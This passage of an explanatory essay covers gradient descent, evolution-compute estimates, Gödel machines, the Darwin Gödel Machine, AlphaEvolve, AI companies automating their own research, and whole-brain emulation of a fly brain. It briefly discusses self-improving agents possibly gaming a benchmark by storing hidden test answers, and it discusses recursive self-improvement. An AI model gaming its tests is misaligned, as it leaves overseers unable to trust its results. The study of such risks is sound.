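4. It computes the *gradient*, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly.
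5. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and returns to step 2 with another example.

The rule for updating a weight *w* is

w_new = w_old − η × (dL/dw),

where L is the loss, dL/dw is the gradient for that weight, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the *learning rate*, which controls the size of the step.

A network with one weight is enough to show the rule at work. Say that a taxi charges £3 a mile, and that the program has to discover the rate from a receipt showing £6 for 2 miles. It predicts a fare by multiplying the miles by *w*, and the loss is the square of the error. The gradient is then 2 × miles × (predicted fare − actual fare). With a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the first three rounds are:

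| Round | Weight | Predicted fare | Loss | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | £2.00 | 16.00 | −16.00 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.80 | £3.60 | 5.76 | −9.60 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2.28 | £4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 | 2.57 |

After ten rounds the weight is 2.99. Nobody typed in the rate of £3 a mile, although here anyone could have found it by dividing 6 by 2. The method becomes useful when there are millions of weights and no such formula. It can fail if the learning rate is too high. At 0.3, the weight would jump from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, getting further from 3 each time.

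This search is less blind than natural selection. Mutations occur without regard to whether they will help, but the gradient shows in advance which way to move each weight. Programmers can also imitate evolution more closely by making random changes and keeping the best, and some apply this method to an agent's own code. But following the gradient is much more common for setting the weights of large networks.

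Ashby had explained why such a search can be practical. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to try. If each component could be settled separately, 100,000 trials would be enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. The weights of a network are not independent, so this shortcut doesn't apply to them directly. But Ashby also noted that search is much faster where small changes have small effects, because a few trials are then enough to find which way to go. Gradient methods depend on this property. He thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain because it often lacks this property. For example, moving a rook by one square can transform the value of a position.

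The program that does the training can be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has published one called nanoGPT, whose two main files have about 300 lines each. One defines the architecture and the other runs the training loop. Together they can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That version has 124 million weights, or roughly 200,000 for every line of code. This count leaves out the large library of other people's software that the program uses. Training also requires a lot of text, about nine billion words and word fragments.

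### What people still have to supply

Somebody has to choose an objective for a training run to produce anything useful. A language model's basic objective is to predict the next word or fragment of a text, and the code for it takes a line or two. Whoever chooses the objective needs a way to score predictions, but doesn't need to understand how good predictions are made. If the scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour, training will push the network towards that behaviour.

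Most of what the network learns comes from data. Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach poorly, because the pupil can't receive more information than they contain. He imagined a child learning a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and concluded that the teacher needs another way to communicate. Language models learn from text that people have written, which contains a great deal of knowledge that the programmer need not have.

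The architecture and the learning rule take more expertise. Someone has to know that following a gradient works, which arrangements of units learn well, and what learning rate to use. Researchers found much of this by trial and error, so the training program is partly the result of a search. The remaining ingredient is computing power, which costs a great deal in large projects.

Natural selection had counterparts to all of these, but nobody supplied them. Survival and reproduction served as the score, and the physical world provided the experience "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom put it.

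### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They started with the 10¹⁹ insects alive at any one time, assumed that each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 operations with a simple model and about 1.2 million with a realistic electrical one, and some models are cruder or more detailed than these. They concluded that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the model, to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

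The lower figure seems a thousand times too low. The crudest model needs about one operation per neuron per second, so simulating 10²⁵ neurons at a billion times their natural speed would require 10³⁴ operations per second. The range is so wide that an error of this size makes little difference.

People usually measure a training run by its total number of operations, so the rate has to be multiplied by the number of seconds in a year, which gives between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated about 10⁴¹ in a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI. The research organisation Epoch AI put the training of Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. This was among the largest runs for which anyone had published an estimate. Companies seldom disclose the figures for newer models, which may well be higher. Even a run a hundred times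 larger than Grok 4's would use less than a billionth of the lowest estimate for evolution.

The evolutionary figures probably greatly overstate what an engineer would need. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring. An engineer could avoid such waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the figures by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

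In other respects the figures may be too low. They cover only nervous systems and leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment. They also assume that one planet is enough. If the Earth was exceptionally lucky, being reasonably sure of success would require simulating evolution on a huge number of planets. The figures are therefore not even a firm upper limit unless one has already answered the objection about luck.

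Neural networks can now do many things that once only human beings could do, and training them used a tiny fraction of these amounts of computation. So search does not always need as much computation as evolution did. But the two are not quite comparable, because evolution had to start without any brains, while a language model learns from text written by people whose brains evolution had already produced.

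### Whether the designer has only moved up a level

One could argue that training is still design, carried out one level higher, and Ashby's examples suggest this. A gardener who chooses a sieve determines which stones will come out of the soil, though he never picks out a stone himself. Similarly, whoever writes the training code determines what kind of network will result, and some researchers think that the right way to understand the network is to study that code. Good training code is also difficult to write. Most possible training programs would produce nothing of interest, and it took decades to find those that work well.

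This is less convincing because the programmer's knowledge doesn't have to change whenever the network's abilities do. In 2024 the programmer Adam Karvonen used a version of nanoGPT to train a network on written records of chess games. It learned to play fairly competent chess, with almost entirely legal moves, although nobody had given it the rules. Nearly the same code had produced a model of English prose. The difference was in the data, and the knowledge of chess came from the people who had played the games. Nobody involved in such a project has to be able to play well, which is one kind of answer to the question in Ashby's title.

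The two kinds of knowledge lead to different ways of fixing a problem. If a conventional chess program mishandles its pawns, its programmer can look for the instructions responsible and rewrite them. Someone who has trained a network can add more games with good pawn play, alter the objective or enlarge the network, then retrain it and see whether it improves. Knowing how networks learn may give them good reasons to expect one of these changes to work, even if they don't know how this network evaluates a pawn.

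Knowing how to train a network is different from knowing how the finished network works, and less useful for explaining or repairing it. But it can be enough to make a capable system, and to improve one as long as better data, a better training program or more computing power still leads to better results. Evolution left no written account of its method, so people have had to reconstruct it from fossils and genes, whereas the makers of a trained network have the training program in a file. A network that learned to write such programs could work from the same file and test changes to it without first finding out what its own weights do.

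## Systems that rewrite their own code

A program that can edit its own code needs a way to decide which edits to keep. It could accept an edit only after proving it will help, or it could try the edit and see whether it helps. Computer scientists worked out the first method in detail more than twenty years ago but have never made it practical. The second method has produced working systems since language models became able to write code.

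### Proof before change

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired it.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, which deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which works systematically through pairs consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof about that rewrite. The designers also supply a utility function, u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The machine runs a rewrite only after proving that

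u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

The right-hand side makes this a demanding condition. Suppose a machine earns one point a second and has 1,000 seconds left. A rewrite that takes 10 seconds to install would double its earnings, for a total of 1,980 points instead of 1,000, but would also delete the proof searcher. If another 100 seconds of searching would turn up a program that triples the earnings and also takes 10 seconds to install, waiting would yield 2,770 points, so the machine should reject the first rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes the test globally optimal, meaning that the machine could not expect to do better by waiting, given its axioms and its way of searching.

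The designers have to write the axioms that the proofs rely on. These describe what each hardware instruction does, what counts as reward, how much time or other resources each action uses, how the environment may respond, and the machine's own initial code. The axioms can describe that code without circularity, just as a program can print its own source. Some useful proofs might be short. For instance, doubling the speed of a routine in the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the time the change takes, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of not making it.

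Longer proofs are hard to find. The searcher tries small programs that generate proofs, and gives each one a share of the running time that shrinks with the program's length. If the programming language has 50 instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10³⁴. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need some 300 million years to run that many. Schmidhuber shows that the search is as fast as possible apart from a constant factor, but for this program that factor is about 10³⁴. The machine could replace its searcher with a better one, but it has to find the first proof with the searcher it already has.

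The lack of suitable axioms is another obstacle. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider giving a language model a new tool for running tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse a model trained for a different set-up, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

Logic also sets limits that more computing power would not remove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there may be real improvements that the machine can never accept. Yampolskiy adds another obstacle. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine should have some such guarantee before it hands control to a successor that reasons in the same way.

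### Testing instead of proving

Zhang and Hu's team kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits itself but replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine evolves *coding agents*. A coding agent is a language model plus the software that lets it work on a programming project: its instructions, its tools for reading and changing files, and the order of its steps. That software is written in Python, so improving it is itself a programming task. The model's weights stayed fixed.

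The first agent was deliberately basic. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files, which could change a file only by overwriting the whole of it. Each round then went as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the basic one.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
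3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on ten programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it goes on to fifty more, and the most promising children take a further 140.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent in step 1 favours agents that score well and agents with few children. If *a* is an agent's score as a fraction and *n* is the number of its working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

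1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that scores 50 per cent and already has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that scores only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12 × 1, so it is slightly more likely to have the next child. A weak agent that contains a good idea can therefore still pass it on.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects that people had checked were solvable. The agent gets a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

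Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might have made. The agents became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single passage. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. About half of the children, however, could no longer edit code, and the program discarded them. A method that tests every change can tolerate this many failures, whereas a Gödel machine would have to rule them out in advance.

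SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed (covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed". These faults make a score of 50 per cent hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing the first agent with the best one, because both used the same model and faced the same kind of tests.

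Another worry is that an agent might have done well by storing the answers to the hidden tests, which the o1 model could read when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this. Their better evidence is that the agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered, against 14.2 per cent for the basic agent.

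The improvements also carried over to some other models, though unevenly. When the researchers replaced the original model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the basic agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot had been tested with o3-mini, a smaller model. When the researchers switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its advantage over the basic agent shrank to 1.2 percentage points (36.8 per cent against 35.6). That agent's new software seems mostly to have made up for weaknesses that a stronger model didn't have.

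### How much self-modification added

An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing agents, which would make the improvement recursive. To test this, the researchers ran the system again with parts switched off. In one version, the basic agent did all the editing, so the agents improved but the editor did not. Another version had no archive, and each new agent came from the latest one that still worked. A third kept the archive but always chose the best scorer as the parent.

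| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Editor never improves | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always picks the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Most of the gain didn't depend on self-modification. An editor that never improved raised the SWE-bench score from 20 to 39 per cent, which is 19 of the 30 points the full system gained. Letting the editor improve added the other 11. Removing the archive did far more harm than stopping the editor from improving, because one bad edit could then spoil everything after it. The full system's best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a method that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

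Eleven points is a respectable difference, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. On 200 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The researchers repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, but they reported no repeats for the versions with parts removed. Those versions also cost less than half as much to run on SWE-bench as the full system. So the experiment provides some evidence of limited recursive improvement.

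It is also unclear how far this counts as self-improvement. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents while o3-mini took the tests, so a higher score did not directly measure skill at editing agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on coding scores as a measure of the ability to self-improve. The agents also could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. People wrote both, along with the advice in o1's instructions, such as keeping new tools general and avoiding loops that might never end.

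OpenHands, an agent that human programmers built around the same model, matched this result, scoring 51 per cent on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The researchers left open whether a longer run would overtake the best commercial agents, and pointed out that the fixed model limits what any software around it can do. They suggested letting a future version rewrite its own training program, which would change the model's weights as well, but did not try it because of the computing it would require.

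### AlphaEvolve and the later systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar cycle to improve programs other than itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A human programmer writes the instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores any program of that kind. Language models then propose changes to programs from a database, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct ones go back into the database. To avoid collecting near-copies of one solution, AlphaEvolve can keep several separate populations or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

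The models use the programming skill they already have. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve does not train them on the problem at hand. They don't need to know beforehand which changes will work, because the evaluator rejects the ones that don't.

Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, the experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They often realised what they should have asked for only after seeing an answer that satisfied the request as written but wasn't what they wanted. AlphaEvolve's users therefore mostly need to know how to recognise a solution.

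One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved helps train Google's Gemini language models. Much of the training time goes into multiplying large grids of numbers, using small routines called kernels. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up these multiplications. The kernels ran 23 per cent faster on average, and training a Gemini model took 1 per cent less time, so the improved kernels had probably accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

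Gemini models were among those proposing the changes, so a model had helped to speed up the training of its successors. Engineers still chose the problem and decided to use the answer. The change was to training code, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not modify. But a faster kernel does the same arithmetic, so it shortens training without changing what a network learns from a given run. The successor becomes more capable only if somebody uses the saved computing time for more training.

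Other researchers have worked on how to choose which agent to edit next. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology presented in 2025, judges an agent by its descendants instead of its own score. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 45 per cent and its children score 44, 45 and 43, while another scores 38 and its children score 41, 47 and 50. The system would rate the second agent higher because its children score higher on average, even though the first is the better programmer. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the group proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to every agent's true value as an ancestor could do what a Gödel machine does. In practice those values are unknown, so the system has to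 estimate them from the descendants it has tested so far.

Some systems can also edit the procedure that produces the edits, which is one of the fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this step to Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents (2026), and reports that such systems have improved in more than one field. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent (2025) changes its own tools while working on a task, without waiting for a separate round of breeding.

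All of these systems change the software around a model. TTT-Discover instead adjusts the model's weights, by training it on the particular problem it is being used to solve. The training procedure changes the weights through the kind of search described in the previous section, so the model is not editing them the way a programmer edits code.

| System | What it changes | Who wrote the loop | Source of programming skill | Knowledge it can do without |
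|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its own software | Its designers, who also write the axioms | None at first; it searches through possible proofs | Which kinds of rewrite usually help |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around a fixed model | The researchers | A trained language model, with advice from a second one | Whether an edit will work; how the model's weights produce its skill |
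| AlphaEvolve | A program that the user chooses | Google DeepMind; the user writes the evaluator | Trained language models | Which changes will score well |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The software of a coding agent | The researchers | A trained language model | Why some agents have better descendants |
| Hyperagents | The agent and the procedure for editing it | The researchers wrote the first version | A trained language model | Which editing procedure is best |
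| TTT-Discover | A model's weights, for one problem | The researchers | A trained language model | What any individual weight does |

In every row except the first, the ability to program came from training on what people had written, so the system did not have to acquire it by modifying itself.

### Hall's threshold

Earlier self-improving programs usually stalled. The best known are AM and Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko could also revise its own rules for searching. Both produced promising results at first, then stopped producing new ones. Yampolskiy gives the simpler example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to itself. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more it would stop getting faster.

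J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether all such systems must stall, or only those below a certain level of ability. He took the idea of a threshold from the theory of computation. A very simple calculating device can do only a few things, but a machine with a modest set of basic operations can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Hall wondered whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a program can improve itself without limit, a property he called *universality*.

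Reaching human level would not prove that a machine could keep improving itself. Hall points out that people might build an AI that is their equal, and that AI might build its own equal, without either being able to build anything smarter. Running the machine faster would not prove it either. A human-level AI at a thousand times human speed could write a book in two or three hours, but it might still be unable to grasp some ideas however long it worked.

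The first argument against universality is that half a century of attempts had failed, and researchers had begun to speak of the "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of expecting a machine to improve itself indefinitely. Animals learn, but no chimpanzee will ever build a chimpanzee-level AI, and people, who learn much more, don't experience runaway growth in intelligence either. There is also a theoretical argument that a system has to make assumptions about what it is likely to find if it is to learn quickly from a few examples, and strong assumptions will eventually mislead it in a world they don't fit.

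Hall found the scientific community the most persuasive example on the other side. A single scientist gets old, forgets things and becomes attached to a theory, but the community can wait for someone with different assumptions. It has also learned to understand things, such as computation, that evolution can hardly have prepared anyone for. Hall argued that if people can build one machine with human intelligence, they can build a community of them. He concluded that universality is possible and that science already has it, though the average individual probably falls just short.

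A few centuries of progress can't show that there is no limit, and Thorstad's figures suggest that science may need ever more people and money to keep its pace. But Hall's example shows how much a system can improve while its basic thinking equipment stays the same. Scientists today have much the same brains as their predecessors in 1600, but they have more knowledge and better instruments and methods. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept its model fixed and improved the software around it, though its gains were tiny by comparison and it had no way to add to its model's knowledge of the world.

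Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. Programming is now among the things language models do best, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow start. His other reason was that even a good theory takes a community years to test and put into practice, and that still applies.

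### The "Catch 22"

Yampolskiy reports an objection, which he credits to Hall's later work, that a system would need greater-than-human ability "to get the ball rolling" on self-improvement. If self-improvement is also the only way to get that ability, this is a "Catch 22", because the system would need the ability before it could begin to acquire it.

The circle depends on that second condition. People could bring a system up to the threshold by other means, such as a better training program, more data or more computing power, and self-improvement would take over from there. Hall proposed roughly this in 2007, writing that people would have to push AI up to the level of research scientists, and have a whole community of them, before unlimited feedback could begin. The objection would then affect when an intelligence explosion happens more than whether it can happen. The objection is stronger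 if the threshold is beyond the reach of human methods, as it is for the makers with a design capacity of 60 in the first section.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, if there is one. Yampolskiy guesses that it is about human level but does not rule out a lower one. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can begin to improve its own software while still well short of the best human programmers. It does not show whether such a system could keep improving, which was Hall's question.

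Yampolskiy reports a second argument from Hall, which doesn't depend on a threshold. An AI that wanted to improve might do better to earn money and buy better hardware or software, because it could not compete with a company as large as Intel at making them. By this argument, as by the one in the first section, a machine has to out-design the whole organisation that would otherwise do the work. This is less of an obstacle when the machine works inside that organisation.

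### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Yampolskiy would call this indirect recursive improvement, because people and software share the work. It goes further than the systems above because the code being worked on includes the training programs that produce new weights.

The companies have published their own measurements of how far this has gone. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. (Code is merged when a project accepts it into its main version.) In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February.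 Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

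The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of its contribution to progress. The model may write most of the lines while people decide which experiments are worth running, and a short change to a learning rule can matter more than thousands of lines of routine software. The 26 per cent figure is a better measure, but even this need not mean much faster progress. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would be finished 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation leaves out that AI could also speed up the people who do the rest and run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

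Outside researchers have tested how well agents do research without human guidance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors reviewed both results and rejected them. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

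Two papers are a small sample, but the pattern fits the systems that rewrite their own code, which do well where a program can score every attempt within minutes or hours. For an open research question, somebody has to decide what would count as an answer, and the agents in this study had no evaluator to do that.

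## How copying a brain would work, and what must be known to do it

The makers in the first section's example could copy a mind at their own level but could not design one. In reality, nobody can do either yet. The best-developed proposal for copying a mind is *whole-brain emulation*, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a computer model of its parts that behaves essentially as the original did.

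Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how copying a brain might work in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They argued that the makers would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change over time, but would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is or how the whole brain produces intelligence. Bostrom also argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that emulation requires knowledge of the brain's basic components, but not of how cognition works or how to program an AI.

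Emulators, which run old console games on modern computers, make this plausible. An emulator's programmers need a copy of the data on the game cartridge and a description of what the console's processor does with each instruction. If both are right, the game will play as it did on the console. The programmers don't need to know how the game's author wrote it, or how to win.

The word "emulation" comes from this kind of software. A simulation only has to match the outward results of the original, whereas an emulation gets the same results from the same internal causes. Suppose, to use Sandberg and Bostrom's example, that synchronised rhythms among neurons join separate features into a single concept. A correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if none of the modellers knows about them.

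But the same roadmap says that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Modellers need theories to decide which data to collect, and they must know something about how whole brains behave to test the result. The claim is therefore that emulation needs little understanding of the mind, though the amount depends on the details of the procedure.

### How much detail to copy

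A console emulator reproduces the bits in the console's memory but not the electric currents in its chips, because small variations in current don't change the outcome of a calculation. Physicists use the term *scale separation* when what happens at one scale doesn't depend on the fine details of a smaller one. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because the small eddies affect the large ones, so a model of the large eddies can't leave the small ones out.

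Emulation will work only if the brain has scale separation at some level that people can scan and computers can simulate. The roadmap drew on a 2007 workshop, where most of the experts expected that level to lie between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each part of a cell. Two of the experts thought early emulations might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes.

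The level also determines how much the makers have to understand. People know the basic mechanics of molecules well, so a model of molecules would need little new theory but an enormous amount of data and computing power. A model of brain regions could run on modest hardware, but its makers would have to know what each region computes, which is not far from knowing how cognition works. The makers can therefore use computing power in place of theory, up to the limit of what is available.

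### The procedure

The usual plan starts with a dead brain, because scanning destroys the tissue.

| Step | What happens | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Chemicals fix the tissue in place | Which structures and molecules have to survive |
| Slice or expand | A machine cuts extremely thin sections, or a gel swells the tissue | How to avoid tearing or distorting it |
| Image | Microscopes photograph all of it | What resolution is enough |
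| Trace the wiring | Software follows each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes | What neurons and synapses look like |
| Assign strengths and cell properties | Modellers estimate how strongly each synapse acts and how easily each cell fires | How structure determines function |
| Find the rules | Experimenters measure how neurons respond and how synapses change | A theory of neurons and of learning at synapses |
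| Run the model | A computer updates every neuron many times a second | How to calculate this efficiently |
| Check it | Researchers compare the model with the original | What the original would have done |

*Scanning* means reading out the state of one particular brain, from preserving the tissue to tracing the wiring. This is copying in the ordinary sense. *Functionalization* means finding the rules by which neurons respond and change, which requires theory. Assigning strengths to connections and properties to cells involves both, because modellers need general knowledge to interpret the images of that one brain.

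Scanning is mainly a problem of scale. The thinnest fibres in a brain are about 50 nanometres across. Electron microscopes can resolve them easily but show only the shapes of cells and little of their chemistry. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells. If it swells sixteenfold, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to separate them. Researchers can also label particular molecules with fluorescent markers to learn some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss.

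Imaging a cubic millimetre of brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres means recording 10¹⁵ cubes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that storing the data would take about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human one. A fast electron microscope that records 200 million cubes a second would take about 80 years to image the mouse brain and 190,000 years to image the human one. More microscopes would shorten the time in proportion, so the obstacles are money and engineering.

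Tracing is still slow, but software has made it much faster. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a fully traced and checked neuron cost about $16,500 in the first project of this kind, on a worm, and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. Researchers imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex containing some 16,000 neurons, but fully checked only 104 of them.

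None of the scanning steps requires anyone to know how a brain thinks, but someone must decide what to record. Scanning destroys the brain, so if an unrecorded protein later turned out to control how synapses behave, the brain could not be scanned again to measure it.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

The fruit fly is the best test so far of how much wiring alone can do. Its adult brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2024, researchers finished a map of the connections in a female's brain, called a *connectome*. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned it into a working model with hardly any functionalization in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

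They used one of the simplest models of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each neuron has a voltage, *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts. Input from other neurons pushes it up or down, and between inputs it leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, sends a signal to every neuron it connects to, and resets. The equation for the voltage is

T × dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest),

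where T is 20 milliseconds and *g* is the input. Whenever a neuron fires, *g* in each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, then fades within a few milliseconds. The jump is upwards if the first neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory.

For example, suppose one neuron has 100 synapses onto another, which is at rest. Solving the equation shows that a single signal raises the second neuron's voltage by about 4.3 millivolts. The second neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so one signal isn't enough, but two in quick succession would be.

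Real neurons differ in shape, size and chemistry, but Shiu and Sterne's team gave every neuron in the model the same constants, which they took from earlier work on flies. They adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They classed each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on its chemical transmitter, which software had predicted.

They then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. MN9 responded in every run when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

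Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond, and that eight of them can activate MN9. In a larger test, the researchers used light to activate 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain in live flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

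Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Activating one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, suppressed feeding in the model unless the sugar signal was very strong, although biologists had thought these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. Live flies behaved the same way. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons both connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

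Overall, experiments agreed with 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test. This figure is a little generous, because 92 of the 106 cell types in the large test had no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87 per cent of them. Without that test, the model scored 84 per cent, which is still good for a model with one adjustable number.

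The model also made two wrong predictions that even a perfectly accurate map would not have fixed, because its rules for how neurons behave were too simple. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend their proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which frees the cells that neuron was suppressing. The model's neurons are all silent until something excites them, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also underestimated the role of another cell type, Usnea, which probably relies on neuropeptides. These small molecules can carry signals to cells well beyond a synapse, and the model doesn't include them.

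The researchers needed to know which neurons detect sugar and which move the proboscis. They did not need a theory of how a fly weighs sweet tastes against bitter ones, because simulating the wiring reproduced this. The result is good evidence for Sandberg and Bostrom's claim, at least for simple reactions in a small brain.

### Giving the fly a body

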